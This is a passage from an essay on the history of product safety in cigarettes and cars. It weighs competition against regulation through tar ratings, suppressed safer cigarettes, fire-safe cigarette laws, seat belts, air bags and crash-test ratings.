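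*Exorcising the Ghost of Cigarette Advertising Past* (2001) uses industry documents and advertisements to argue that collusion among the tobacco companies, not the FTC, ended the fear advertising of 1952–54. The heads of the major companies had met in New York in December 1953 to plan a joint response to the cancer studies. If the companies could restrain one another without the government's help, competition on health was more fragile than Calfee believed. But their private agreement didn't prevent the tar derby three years later, and their advertising code broke down in 1966 once the FTC stopped supporting a ban. The evidence clearly favours Calfee on the narrower question of who ended the tar derby.

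His larger claim was that competition made smoking safer. It depends on whether less tar in the test meant less tar in the smoker.

### Why the tar number stopped working

The FTC's machine smoked every cigarette the same way, taking a two-second puff of fixed size once a minute until the cigarette had burned down to a set length. Companies could lower the machine's readings without changing the tobacco much. The US National Cancer Institute lists three methods: filters that trap part of the smoke, paper that burns faster, and small ventilation holes around the filter that let in air with each puff.

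An invented example shows how the last two work together:

1. A cigarette without holes gives the machine 10 puffs with 1.5 milligrams of tar in each, for a rating of 15.
2. The maker adds holes, so that half of each puff is air. A puff now carries 0.75 milligrams.
3. Faster-burning paper means that the machine, still puffing once a minute, gets only 8 puffs. The rating falls to 6.
4. A smoker's lips or fingers cover the holes, and each puff carries 1.5 milligrams again.
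5. The smoker puffs more often than the machine and gets 10 puffs. The total is 15 milligrams, the same as before.

The holes in cigarette filters dilute nicotine as well as tar. People who depend on nicotine therefore adjust how they smoke, often without noticing, until they get close to their usual amount. They can cover the holes, take bigger or more frequent puffs, inhale more deeply or smoke more cigarettes. This behavior, which researchers call compensation, also increases the tar they take in and can cancel out the benefit of a lower tar rating.

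Calfee knew about the problem and cited the early research. Kozlowski and colleagues found in 1980 that blocking the holes raised tar and nicotine by between 59% and 293%. Gori and Lynch found in 1983 that smokers' intake differed by only 30–40% between cigarettes whose nicotine ratings differed by as much as a factor of seven. The roughly 40% fall in average tar ratings between 1967 and 1981 therefore overstates any fall in what reached smokers' lungs, probably by a lot.

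His first reply was that compensation mattered less in the 1950s because companies had cut tar by changing the tobacco and trapping tar in the filter, not by diluting the smoke. The distinction is fair, and it makes the tar derby a better example of competition improving a product than the later race for low ratings. But the 1950s cuts also lowered nicotine, so smokers still had a reason to draw harder.

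Calfee also replied that the FTC's fixed test stood in the way of better measures. The dispute over Barclay, a cigarette that Brown & Williamson introduced in 1981, partly supports him, because rivals exposed a misleading number, as his theory would predict. Reynolds and Philip Morris complained that smokers got far more tar and nicotine from Barclay than its rating indicated, and the FTC eventually won an injunction against the use of its figures in Barclay's advertising.

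However, compensation affected many low-tar brands. Another manufacturer, Liggett & Myers, sided with Brown & Williamson and argued that the ratings were deceptive for most cigarettes. Reynolds and Philip Morris, whose own low-tar brands depended on the test, attacked the brand that gained most from it rather than the test itself. An unregulated contest would probably not have avoided this. Ventilation would have lowered the tar reading on any simple machine test, and a company that gave up the holes in its filters would have had to advertise a higher one.

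In 1986 Calfee wrote that studies of lung cancer showed death rates falling roughly in proportion to tar. A 2001 National Cancer Institute review of low-tar cigarettes rejected that reading. It found no evidence that fifty years of changes in cigarette design had benefited public health, and it warned that people had switched to low-tar brands out of concern for their health when they might otherwise have quit. The review covers the fifty years as a whole, so it doesn't show that the tar cuts of 1957–59 were worthless, but it does mean that nobody can count the fall in tar as lives saved.

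Cigarette companies competed to improve their published tar figures. They let filters weaken while no figures were being published. After publication resumed, they first removed some tar and later found cheaper ways to improve their scores.

### Liggett's palladium cigarette and Reynolds's Premier

Another approach was to change what the smoke contained. Liggett began work on a safer cigarette in 1955 and eventually added palladium, a metal, to the tobacco to help destroy cancer-causing compounds as it burned. The company called this cigarette XA internally. Its tar did not cause cancerous tumours when researchers painted it on the skin of mice. The result was promising, but it could not show how the smoke would affect human lungs or hearts.

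Under Calfee's theory, Liggett was the kind of company likely to break ranks. Media Awareness Project's *Trial May Shed Light On Demise Of 'Safer' Cigarette*, a reposted news story, describes a struggling firm that had once thought the XA would save its business. Taste doesn't seem to have been the obstacle, because according to SourceWatch, a wiki on corporate influence, Liggett had made versions it believed were of commercial quality. Yet it abandoned the project around 1979 without selling any.

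Fear of lawsuits is the best-documented reason. In the two-firm example, liability gave a company a reason to keep a safeguard. *Pure Smoke* (Givelber, 2005) explains how, with cigarettes, liability could give a company a reason not to sell a safer one. As long as nobody could make a safer cigarette, a company was not at fault for failing to sell one. A successful XA would have shown juries that the older brands could have been less dangerous. A Liggett executive wrote that any activity in the United States would "increase risk of cancer litigation on existing products".

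Keeping the XA off the market also carried a legal risk. According to notes quoted in Media Awareness Project's *Did Tobacco Firms Squelch 'Safe' Cigarette?*, withholding it could look like a conspiracy. Liggett accepted that risk rather than the legal risk of selling it.

The evidence that rivals threatened Liggett is weaker. James Mold, who helped direct Liggett's research, said the company's president had told him that a Philip Morris executive had vowed to retaliate. Lawrence Meyer, a former Liggett lawyer, testified about a warning from Brown & Williamson. He had heard of it from a colleague who had since died, and Media Awareness Project's *Ex-Tobacco Lawyer Testifies For State About Research* reports that Meyer sometimes seemed unsure about the word "threat". Both accounts are second-hand, and they name different companies. The cigarette makers denied suppressing the XA.

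According to SourceWatch's *Project XA*, the US government later alleged in court that Brown & Williamson had threatened to shut Liggett out of the industry's joint legal defence over the XA, because selling it would amount to an admission about all other cigarettes. If this is true, liability gave the companies a reason to collude. One company's safer product would have increased every company's legal risk, and its rivals could use the shared defence to stop it.

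Givelber also describes an apparent "gentleman's agreement" among the companies not to produce a safer cigarette, though he says they often broke it. Reynolds went further than Liggett had, and in 1988 began selling Premier, which heated tobacco instead of burning it, in a few test cities. According to Givelber, Reynolds acknowledged in internal documents that only a product of this type could eliminate "biological activity", the industry's euphemism for causing cancer.

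Reynolds withdrew Premier in 1989. Smokers had complained that it tasted and smelled bad and was hard to light, and health groups had asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to regulate it as a drug. It most likely failed because customers disliked it. Fear of liability did not always keep new designs off the market, since Reynolds sold Premier even though it had far more past customers who might sue than Liggett had.

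### The 2006 judgment and the end of "light" labels

The federal government argued the suppression theory in *United States v. Philip Morris*, a civil racketeering case filed in 1999. Judge Gladys Kessler refused in 2004 to dismiss the claim before trial. In August 2006, after a nine-month trial, she ruled that the government had not proved that the companies deliberately chose not to market less hazardous cigarettes, as the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy* reported. Fear of lawsuits remains a plausible motive for Liggett, but the ruling is a good reason not to present the XA as a proven case of collusion.

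Judge Kessler ruled that the companies had discouraged smokers from quitting by distorting the truth about low-tar "light" brands. By then, low-tar cigarettes made up more than 80% of American sales. Kessler ordered the companies to stop using "light", "low tar" and similar words, according to Convenience Store News' *Judge Decides Against Tobacco Cos. in Racketeering Suit*. She exempted Liggett from the penalties because she thought it unlikely to break the law again. An appeals court upheld the findings of liability and almost all of the remedies in May 2009, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids.

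In 2008 the FTC withdrew its 1966 policy on tar figures. In June 2009 Congress passed a law that gave the FDA authority over tobacco products and banned "light", "low" and "mild" from cigarette labels and advertising unless the agency approved them. Until then the federal government had regulated what companies said about cigarettes far more than how they made them, although several states had begun to require cigarettes that were less likely to start fires.

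The companies replaced the banned words with colours. Camel Lights became Camel Blue, and smokers already knew which pack was which.

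## Fire-safe cigarettes and state standards

Cigarettes also kill people by starting fires. A cigarette that falls onto a sofa or bed can smoulder unnoticed for as long as 30 minutes before a fire breaks out, by which time the smoker may be asleep, according to Convenience Store News' *Tobacco Industry Prepares to Meet Deadline for Fire-Safe Cigarettes*. Alpert, Carpenter and colleagues (2005), in *"Fire Safer" Cigarettes*, put the American toll for 2001 at 31,200 fires and 830 deaths, not counting firefighters. Two in five victims were people in the building other than the smoker. A smoker choosing a brand may give little weight to the risk to neighbours, and few smokers expect to fall asleep with a lit cigarette.

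Fire-safe cigarettes usually have two or three thin bands of less porous paper along their length. According to *Standard reference cigarettes for quality control of ignition test results (2000s)*, a history by NIST, the US government's measurement institute, the bands restrict the flow of oxygen and absorb heat. The cigarette tends to go out when it burns down to a band, unless a smoker is puffing on it and drawing in enough air to carry the burn past. Despite their name, these cigarettes can still start fires.

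Congress ordered research into fire-safe cigarettes long before any state required them. A 1984 law set up a study group that included the tobacco and furniture industries, fire experts and health advocates. In 1987 the group concluded that a cigarette less likely to ignite furniture was technically feasible and might be commercially feasible. Making cigarettes thinner, using less tobacco and using less porous paper all made ignition less likely.

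A second law, passed in 1990, led to two laboratory tests. NIST (2001) reported that the 14 best-selling brands ignited the test fabrics almost every time. Six other brands already on sale were much less likely to do so and gave off similar amounts of tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide. Smokers could not easily tell which brands those were, and neither law gave any agency the power to make companies change their cigarettes.

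### Why rivals did not copy Merit

Philip Morris announced in January 2000 that it had developed a slower-burning paper. Deseret News' *Philip Morris testing slow burn cigarette* reported that the company first wanted to learn whether smokers would put up with a cigarette that might go out between puffs. Later that year, Philip Morris began using banded paper nationwide in Merit, one of its smaller brands.

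No law required the change, so it was a voluntary safety choice, but a limited one. The company kept ordinary paper in Marlboro, its bestseller, and the new Merit was only a partial improvement. *Time to legislate for fire-safe cigarettes in Australia* (Chapman and Balmain, 2004) cites a comparison in which 73% of Merits and all of the other factory-made cigarettes burned their full length when left alone.

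The other companies did not follow, and smokers' complaints are the most obvious explanation. In three company taste tests of 600 people each, smokers had shown no preference for the old Merit over the new one. But in September 2000 alone, 500 callers told the company they disliked the way the new Merit went out. Some said they would hoard old Merits or switch to another company's brand.

Merit's market share shrank over the next four years. A Philip Morris spokesman said complaints were only one of several causes, and Merit had already been losing share in the early 1990s, so the bands don't explain all of the decline. Even so, rivals had seen a company pay for a safety feature without any visible gain in sales. Wayne wrote in *Fire Safety* that Philip Morris came to call the product a commercial failure.

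Cost was probably a weaker obstacle. In 2004 Philip Morris expected to spend several million dollars on banded paper for all its New York cigarettes. Adults in the state were buying about four packs each a month, or nearly 700 million packs a year. If Philip Morris sold about half of them, in line with its national share, the paper cost it a cent or two a pack. Reynolds said the same year that it was struggling to find enough banded paper, which is a serious problem for a company facing a deadline, but it could have started four years earlier.

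Patents on the banded paper, which Philip Morris had developed, may have slowed the other companies at first. But Connolly, Alpert and colleagues noted in *Effect of the New York State cigarette fire safety standard* that all the major companies had access to the paper by 2005. Chapman and Balmain suggested another method, simply leaving out the citrates that companies commonly added to cigarette paper to keep it burning. In the comparison that included Merit, every hand-rolled cigarette in nearly citrate-free paper went out.

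Fear of lawsuits is the explanation best supported by company documents, as it is for Liggett's palladium cigarette. Chapman and Balmain quote a 1983 British American Tobacco document, according to which the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying group, had decided not to work actively on self-extinguishing cigarettes "for product liability reasons". The reasoning was probably the same as Liggett's, with burn victims as the likely plaintiffs. Selling a safer cigarette did not end the legal risk. In 2004 the US Justice Department accused Philip Morris of concealing fire hazards in Merit.

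The 1983 document describes a joint decision, made 17 years before the banded Merit went on sale. That decision explains the industry's inaction in the 1980s better than it explains Reynolds's or Lorillard's in 2001. A single owner of every brand would have had the same legal worry, so competition was not the only cause of the long delay. Competition mattered more after 2000, when a Merit smoker tired of relighting could switch to a Camel that stayed lit.

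### New York's standard

New York passed its cigarette fire-safety law in 2000, sixteen years after a legislator first introduced the bill, and the standard took effect on 28 June 2004. Manufacturers had to certify in writing that their cigarettes met the standard. A wholesaler who knowingly sold uncertified cigarettes faced a penalty of up to $10,000 per sale. Shops had about six months to clear their old stock.

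In the required test, a technician lights a cigarette and lays it on ten layers of filter paper in still air. The paper absorbs some of the heat, as a bed or an upholstered chair might. A type of cigarette passes if at least 30 of the 40 tested go out before burning their full length.

Because each test uses only 40 cigarettes, chance affects the result. A type that burned through exactly a quarter of the time in the long run would still fail about two tests in five, while one that burned through 10% of the time would fail less than once in 500 tests. A manufacturer that wants to pass reliably therefore has to aim well below the limit.

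Connolly and colleagues bought five popular types of cigarette in New York, Massachusetts and California and had them tested by a laboratory. On average, 10% of the New York cigarettes burned their full length, compared with 99.8% of those from the other two states. One of the five New York types exceeded the limit in that sample, at 30%. The companies were making two versions of the same cigarettes and selling the more dangerous one wherever the law allowed it.

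Before the standard took effect, the state's convenience stores estimated that it could cut cigarette sales by 40%. Connolly and colleagues found no fall in sales through February 2005, compared with the previous year or with the other two states. Stores were still selling some old stock in the early months, but a drop near 40% would still have been easy to see.

New York smokers did notice the change. In a 2004 survey, 17% said their cigarettes often went out between puffs, compared with 6% of smokers in other states. The New Yorkers were no more likely than the other smokers to have tried to quit, but the survey included only 143 of them, so it could have missed a small effect.

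The feature that Merit smokers had disliked was still a nuisance, but smokers could no longer avoid it by switching brands. A company lost few customers by adding the bands because its competitors had to add them too, as with the binding standard in the two-firm example. Smokers could still roll their own cigarettes or buy packs in another state, but sales figures suggest that few shopped elsewhere.

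Philip Morris supported a national law but not separate state laws, according to Alpert and colleagues. A national law would have imposed the same costs on its rivals and spared it from making two versions of each brand. But bills in Congress to reduce cigarette fires had been failing since the 1970s, so waiting for Congress could have meant having no law.

Vermont's standard took effect in 2006 and California's at the start of 2007, and Insurance Journal (2007) reported that 15 more states adopted laws that year. A campaign coordinated by the National Fire Protection Association, a nonprofit that writes fire codes, urged the remaining states to follow. Each new law gave manufacturers less reason to keep making ordinary cigarettes for the states without one. An official at ASTM, the organisation that publishes the ignition test, predicted in an ANSI publication that the industry might soon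 reach a tipping point and switch entirely to fire-safe cigarettes. Wyoming's law, the last of the 50, took effect in July 2011.

### Fire deaths before and after the laws

The standard's effect on deaths is much less certain than its effect on cigarettes. Claims Journal's *N.Y. ‘Fire-Safe’ Cigarette Law Credited with Saving Lives* (2005) gave New York's figures for deaths from cigarette fires as 44 in 2001, 38 in 2002 and 28 in 2004. But the decline began before the standard took effect halfway through 2004.

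The NFPA credited the laws with a 30% fall in deaths from smoking-related fires nationwide between 2003 and 2011. Its main argument, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Real Progress at Curbing Smoking Fires* (2013), was that the number of smokers had fallen by only 4% over the same years.

However, 2011 was an unusually good year. *Home Fires Started by Smoking* (Ahrens, 2019), a later NFPA report, shows that deaths in these fires rose from about 490 in 2011 to 660 in 2016, the highest number since 2006, even though every state had the standard by then. The number of smokers also gives little indication of where they smoke. Among households with at least one smoker, the share that banned smoking indoors rose from 10% in the early 1990s to almost half in 2010–11.

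Yau and Marshall (2014), in *Association between fire-safe cigarette legislation and residential fire deaths*, compared each state's rate of home fire deaths before and after its fire-safe cigarette law, using nearly 30,000 deaths from 2000 to 2010. After adjusting for differences between states and changes in population, they found that deaths from home fires of all kinds were 19% lower after the laws. They did not adjust for the nationwide decline in fire deaths, so their estimate includes any benefit from smoke alarms, less smoking and less flammable furniture.

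The 19% reduction in home fire deaths is also too large for the laws alone to have caused. Cigarettes caused about a quarter of American fire deaths in the late 1990s, so the laws would have had to prevent roughly three-quarters of those deaths, far more than even the NFPA claimed.

A better design uses the fact that states adopted the standard at different times. Bonander, Jakobsson and Nilson (2017), in *Are fire safe cigarettes actually fire safe?*, compared changes in states that had just adopted it with changes over the same period in states that had not. This removes trends that all the states share. Using data from 1999 to 2014, they found no statistically significant effect on total fire deaths or on the number of fires that cigarettes caused. Deaths from cigarette fires seemed to fall, but this result disappeared when the analysis allowed for a separate trend in each state or compared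 cigarette fires with other fires.

Their study does not prove that the standard failed. Its estimates suggested a fall of about 5% in total fire deaths, too small to distinguish from chance. If cigarettes cause a quarter of fire deaths, a 5% fall would still be about a fifth of the deaths from cigarettes. The records of causes are also poor, because fire departments left the cause blank for 41% of fires and 54% of fatal ones. The standard may have saved a worthwhile number of lives, but the evidence doesn't support a confident figure, and the early claims of 30% or more were probably too high.

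Changes in furniture complicate the comparison in both directions. New flammability rules for mattresses and upholstery may explain some of the reduction in deaths that the NFPA credited to fire-safe cigarettes. But laboratories tested furniture with ordinary cigarettes, and as those became less likely to start fires, fabrics and cushions that would once have failed began to pass. NIST had to produce a cigarette that burned like those of 1992 to keep the tests as strict as before.

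### Why the ignition test was harder to game than tar scores

Smokers cannot cancel out the bands by changing how they puff, as they could with a low tar rating, because the danger arises when nobody is puffing on the cigarette.

Companies also had less to gain from a better fire-safety score than from a better tar score, because the fire standard is pass or fail and every legal brand passes. Once a cigarette goes out reliably enough to pass, making it go out more often would mostly annoy smokers.

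Even if no one games the test, it can be a poor guide to real fires. Bonander and colleagues cite several laboratory studies that found little difference between banded and ordinary cigarettes on mattresses, couches and upholstery. Earlier NIST research linked good results in its ignition tests to fewer ignitions of real furniture, so the experiments conflict. The test uses flat, uniform filter paper, but a cigarette in a bed may lie in a fold of the blanket, which could keep it hot enough to burn past the bands.

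## Seat belts and air bags

Philip Morris's rivals could point to Merit as evidence that a safer product loses customers. Sales figures offer little support for a similar claim carmakers had long made about Ford, that its 1956 advertising campaign proved "safety doesn't sell".

Ford fitted its 1956 cars with stronger door latches, a recessed steering wheel that would give way slowly in a crash, and a plastic-backed mirror to hold broken glass. It called the package Lifeguard Design. Seat belts and padding for the dashboard and sun visors were optional, at $25 for both or $16 for the padding alone. No law required any of these features. *Seat Belts* (Ronan, 1979), a history written for the US Department of Transportation, reports that Ford raised its advertising budget by 30% to $21.8 million and set aside a third of it to promote safety.

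About 45% of buyers ordered the padding. Ford said one in seven ordered seat belts, though by another count it was 11%. By comparison, only 4% of Ford's customers had ordered power steering in its first year. Robert McNamara, the Ford vice-president behind the campaign, told Congress that demand for belts far exceeded the company's expectations. Suppliers used to making about 50 buckles a month had to make 1,000 a day.

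### Ford against Chevrolet

Henry Ford II, who ran the company, supposedly complained that "McNamara is selling safety, but Chevrolet is selling cars". Curbside Classic's *1956 Ford Customline* repeats the remark without giving a source. Ronan's figures for each brand's share of new cars show why the remark caught on and why it misleads.

| | 1955 | 1956 | 1957 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ford** | 21.9% | 23.1% | 25.0% |
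| **Chevrolet** | 22.8% | 26.3% | 24.3% |

Ford's share rose in 1956, but Chevrolet's rose almost three times as much. Chevrolet, a General Motors (GM) brand, had restyled its cars and was winning stock-car races, while the new Ford looked much like the old one. In 1957, when Ford was again advertising style and power, it overtook Chevrolet.

Most buyers probably cared more about style than safety, but there is no sign that safety drove customers away. In a Ford survey, 14% of those who bought a 1956 model gave safety as their main reason for buying it. Some Ford executives believed the campaign added about 200,000 sales, but this is hard to check. Yearly sales figures are also only a rough measure of the campaign's effect, because in late January 1956 Ford told its advertising staff to play down safety, and it had new advertisements running by March.

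Pressure from GM may have contributed to that decision. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader later wrote that GM executives had complained to Ford's sales chief and to former GM men in Ford's management. Ronan relays this account but doesn't confirm it. GM had a motive because it sold about half of all new cars. Like the largest cigarette companies in the early 1950s, it had the most to lose if talk of danger put customers off.

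An industry agreement against seat belts had already failed. In 1955 a committee of the carmakers' trade association, chaired by GM's safety engineer, concluded that belts were not essential and that companies should not offer them, even as an option. Ford and Chrysler refused to accept the report, and the association never published it. After Ford began advertising safety, GM decided to offer belts too.

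Competition therefore spread seat belts even though the largest company had tried to discourage them, but it did not ensure their quality. When Consumers Union tested 39 brands in 1956, two-thirds failed, including belts that Chevrolet and Pontiac dealers sold as options. Buyers could see whether a car had belts but could not tell whether the belts would hold in a crash.

Ford dropped the advertising but kept the new latches and steering wheel on its cars, so pressure from a rival did not make it remove a safeguard. The campaign's failure mattered more for its effect on other companies, which took it as a reason not to add safeguards of their own.

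### The 1966 safety law

Cost gave carmakers another reason not to make seat belts standard. A belt cost Ford about $5, so belts for five people would have cost $25 a car, or more than $37.5 million across the 1.5 million cars it expected to sell. If Ford made belts standard and no law required its competitors to do the same, it would have to charge more than they did or accept a lower profit.

The first push came from a New York law. According to *Safety Sells* (Albaum, 2005), the law led the major carmakers to announce in 1961 that all their 1962 models would have anchor points for front lap belts. They later agreed to make the belts themselves standard from January 1964. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that insurers support, published this history. Albaum was not a neutral observer, because he had worked for an insurer that campaigned for air bags and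 had sat on the IIHS board.

Road deaths rose from 38,000 in 1961 to 53,000 in 1966. Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* blamed the design of cars, and GM made matters worse for the industry by hiring private detectives to investigate him. Carmakers proposed to write voluntary standards together, with an exemption from antitrust law. Congress instead passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act without an opposing vote, and President Johnson signed it in September 1966.

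The act required the government to set binding minimum standards for every new vehicle. In its report on the bill, a Senate committee said it could not judge whether safety really failed to sell, but that the industry's belief in the idea had plainly led it to spend too little on safety. The committee also thought that buyers had no means of comparing one car's safety with another's. (The government began publishing crash-test scores only in 1979.)

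The act required standards to specify how well a car must protect people, not which device it must use. This let companies compete to find the best or cheapest method, and later let them meet an air bag rule without fitting air bags.

Seat belts were among the first things the new standards required, but most people did not wear them. As late as 1983, only 14% of drivers in a survey of 19 cities wore one.

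### GM's first air bags

An air bag protects people who have not buckled up. Waters explains in *Overblown* that a sensor detects the sudden deceleration of a crash and sets off chemical pellets, which fill the bag with nitrogen in about three-hundredths of a second. An American inventor applied for a patent on the idea in 1952, but engineers took about two decades to make it work in a car.

GM originally planned to build a million cars with air bags for the 1974 and 1975 model years. In 1973 it cut the plan to 150,000, blaming tooling problems and the way the government was setting its standards. It eventually built about 10,000, all of them large models, and stopped after the 1976 model year.

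Competition is a weak explanation for GM's withdrawal of air bags, because there is little sign that rivals took customers from GM by leaving them out. GM said customers did not want air bags, but many buyers did not know they could have one, and GM officials later admitted they had done little to promote them. The oil crisis had also severely reduced sales of large cars, the only kind in which GM offered air bags. Edward Cole, the GM president who had championed them, retired in 1974.

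### A rule delayed and rescinded

Regulators had been trying since around 1970 to require "passive" restraints, meaning air bags or belts that fastened themselves, but carmakers resisted. After Henry Ford II met President Nixon in 1971, the White House intervened, and regulators allowed interlocks as an alternative for 1974 models. An interlock prevented a car from starting until the people in front had buckled up.

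Belt use rose sharply, but drivers hated the interlock, especially when it malfunctioned and left them stranded. The House of Representatives voted 339 to 49 to ban the requirement, and it was gone by the end of 1974. Every company had faced the same rule, so none had lost customers to a rival by obeying it. The standard failed because voters would not accept it, and the backlash made politicians wary of air bags for another decade.

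A later rule would have required passive restraints from the 1982 model year. Arnould and Grabowski (1981), in *Auto Safety Regulation*, weighed its costs and benefits and found a strong case for automatic belts but a mixed one for air bags. The Reagan administration delayed the rule and then rescinded it in 1981. It reasoned that nearly all carmakers planned to comply by installing detachable automatic belts, and that people might use these no more than ordinary belts.

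The insurer State Farm, which had to pay for crash injuries, challenged the decision in court. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* that rescinding the rule was arbitrary. It said that if detachable belts were the problem, regulators should have seriously considered requiring air bags alone or belts that people could not detach. The court did not order the government to require air bags, but regulators now needed a much better justification to drop the rule.

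### The 1984 rule and Chrysler's reversal

In July 1984, Transportation Secretary Elizabeth Dole issued a rule requiring carmakers to fit passive restraints in some of their 1987 models and in all cars by the 1990 model year, unless enough states passed laws requiring people to wear seat belts. Carmakers responded by lobbying for state belt laws, hoping to escape the rule, while insurers and safety groups tried to have the laws written so that they would not count toward the total. California's law would have become void if the federal government had counted it.

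Both sides got part of what they wanted. Belt use in the 19 cities rose from 14% in 1984 to 42% in 1987, and the rule on passive restraints stayed in place.

Most carmakers first planned to comply by installing automatic belts, which were cheaper than air bags. To encourage air bags, regulators let a car with a driver's air bag count towards compliance even if the front passenger had only an ordinary belt. Ford offered driver air bags on two modestly priced models for about $815, but by February 1987 it had sold fewer than 750 cars with them. Mercedes-Benz, whose customers were richer, had little trouble selling them.

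In May 1988 Chrysler became the first American company to commit to making air bags standard equipment. Its chief executive, Lee Iacocca, had bitterly opposed them in the 1970s as president of Ford. Chrysler ran advertisements with the line "Who says you can't teach an old dog new tricks?" Ford made a similar announcement for its Lincoln Continental a month later.

Chrysler was the smallest of the three big American carmakers, much as Lorillard had been one of the smaller cigarette companies when it advertised Kent's filter. But Chrysler's decision was only partly voluntary, because every 1990 model would need some kind of passive restraint and the company could choose only which kind to fit.

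In March 1990 two Chrysler LeBarons with air bags collided head-on in Virginia, and both drivers walked away, although only one had been wearing a belt. Chrysler used the crash in a large television campaign. More than 500,000 cars of the 1989 model year had driver air bags, as did 2.3 million, or 27% of new cars, for 1990. By the 1994 model year air bags were in 91% of car models, and the Wall Street Journal was reporting that GM had fallen behind because too many of its cars lacked passenger air bags.

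Congress finally required air bags by name in December 1991. The law required them for the driver and front passenger in all new cars by the 1998 model year and in all light trucks, including vans and pickups, a year later. Carmakers did not object to the law's aim, but they objected to its naming a specific technology.

### Mandate or market

Albaum argues that air bags would probably have disappeared in the early 1980s without government help. Suppliers had invested in them because they expected a rule, and when the rule seemed to have been abandoned, federal contracts helped keep a few of those suppliers in business. On this view, companies would not have adopted air bags without a mandate, and buyers began to want them only after regulation had put enough of them on the road.

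Mannering and Winston (1995), in *Automobile Air Bags in the 1990s*, studied what buyers would pay for air bags and how carmakers responded. They concluded that carmakers offered air bags because customers were willing to pay for them, and that this willingness grew as people heard about real crashes from the news and from friends. They thought the market had generally worked efficiently, which cast doubt on the value of safety regulation. Waters reports that they also thought air bags would have become widespread without a rule requiring them.

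Their estimates imply that buyers valued a life saved at $3.0 million. Economists calculate this figure by dividing what people pay for a device by how much it lowers their chance of dying. For example, someone who pays $300 for an air bag that lowers the risk of death by 1 in 10,000 over the life of the car in effect values a life at $3 million. Waters used $2.0 million in his own cost-benefit calculation, so these buyers do not seem to have undervalued their safety.

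Surveys also suggest that demand grew. *Air bags are accepted despite lingering questions*, published by Quirk's, describes a poll in which 44% of American adults said they would pay $500 extra for a car with an air bag, up from 29% in 1990. People often overstate what they will pay, but that alone would not explain the increase.

The alternative that buyers faced weakens Mannering and Winston's argument. From the 1990 model year, every new car had to have a passive restraint, so buyers chose between an air bag and an automatic belt, not between an air bag and nothing. In a 1986 government survey, 60% of people preferred ordinary belts to automatic ones. Some of the demand for air bags may therefore have come from people avoiding automatic belts, which they disliked and which were in cars only because of the rule.

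Two cases that American rules did not cover give their view some support. European carmakers competed on air bags in the early 1990s without a European law requiring them. Volvo introduced side air bags in its 1995 models, and other companies followed, also without a mandate. But European interest grew after reports of American experience with air bags, and side air bags extended a technology that buyers already trusted.

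The mandate view better fits the period up to about 1988, when GM's offer had failed and Ford's was selling badly. After that, buyers wanted air bags sooner than the law required them, and competition drove much of their spread. The 1991 law probably changed little for drivers of ordinary cars. It may have mattered more for passengers in light trucks, since only 18% of new light trucks had a passenger air bag in 1995.

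Injury lawsuits played a smaller part, as far as the record shows. Roger Maugh, Ford's safety director in the mid-1980s, told Albaum that the company had to get people restrained "or we were forever going to be exposed to problems in litigation". Fear of lawsuits thus gave Ford a reason to make its cars safer, though it had given Liggett a reason not to sell a safer product. But Ford first responded by installing motorised belts, so that fear explains its interest in restraints better than it explains its choice of air bags. Ford's marketing staff had also decided that safety would help sell cars. State Farm's case against the government had a much clearer effect than any injury suit.

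### Lives saved and deaths caused

Federal regulators estimated that by January 2004 air bags had saved almost 14,000 people in the United States. In *Automobile driver fatalities in frontal impacts*, Zador and Ciccone (1993) compared drivers' deaths in frontal crashes, where air bags should help, with deaths in other crashes, where they should not. They estimated that air bags reduced all driver deaths by about 19%. A 2001 government estimate put the reduction at 14% for air bags alone. Seat belts have a far larger effect. According to figures that Waters cites, a lap and shoulder belt cuts a driver's risk of death by 45%, and adding an air bag raises the reduction to 50%.

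People who feel safer may drive less carefully. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, followed 1,307 drivers in Washington State from 1992 to 1996 and found that air bags had no significant effect on collisions or injuries. They suggested that drivers had used the extra protection to travel faster. But only 16 of the accidents in their sample caused an evident injury or worse, far too few to rule out a moderate benefit. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that the driver death rate was 16% lower in cars with air bags than in earlier versions of the same models without them, which makes it unlikely that faster driving cancelled out the benefit.

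Air bags also killed people, often in minor crashes they would otherwise have survived. By 1997, the IIHS had counted 61 such deaths and estimated that air bags had saved more than 1,700 lives. Many of the dead were babies in rear-facing seats or young children who were not wearing belts. Short drivers who sat close to the wheel were also at risk. Until 1997, passenger air bags probably killed more children under 13 than they saved.

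Lomasky (1997) objected in *Sudden Impact* that saving about two dozen lives for each one lost did not by itself justify the law. Most of those killed were children or old, frail or short people, so the law, Lomasky argued, was knowingly making one group safer at the expense of another.

The federal standard contributed to these deaths. Its crash test required a car to protect an average-sized man who was not wearing a belt, so the bag had to inflate with great force, its outer edge moving at about 300 kilometres an hour. Many European air bags were 30–50% smaller because most drivers there wore belts, and small studies of European crashes found none of the serious problems seen in America. Ford had also warned regulators in 1986 that it had not yet solved the danger to children sitting too close to a passenger air bag.

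The government kept the requirement but changed the test, which let carmakers install less forceful air bags from the 1998 model year. Owners at special risk could get permission to fit a switch that turned the bag off. A public campaign urged parents to put children in the back seat. Deaths from air bags fell after 1997, although it is hard to separate the effect of the new design from that of the campaign. A rule in 2000 required more advanced air bags, phased in from September 2003.

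When similar worries arose about side air bags, regulators asked the industry to write its own tests for preventing injuries to children. The companies finished them in less than two years.

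## Crash-test ratings and the automatic braking pledge

In March 2016, 20 carmakers pledged to make automatic emergency braking standard on nearly all new cars and light trucks sold in the United States. The system senses an imminent crash and brakes if the driver has not braked hard enough or at all. No law required it, and all 20 companies kept the pledge. They made it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, and to IIHS, the insurers' research group. Both organisations also published crash ratings, which had already changed how companies built cars.

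### How the ratings began

A 1972 law required the government to tell buyers how well different cars protect people in a crash, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. In a speech published by NRSPP, an Australian road-safety programme, Joan Claybrook, who ran NHTSA in the late 1970s, described how the ratings finally started. In 1978 the president of GM told her that his company tested its cars at 31 mph to check that they met the 30 mph crash standard. She had assumed that carmakers left a margin of 4 or 5 mph.

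NHTSA had just issued a bitterly disputed air bag rule with a 30 mph crash test, so requiring a higher test speed was politically impossible. Claybrook's staff suggested crashing cars at 35 mph, which involves 36% more energy than a 30 mph crash, and publishing the results by make and model.

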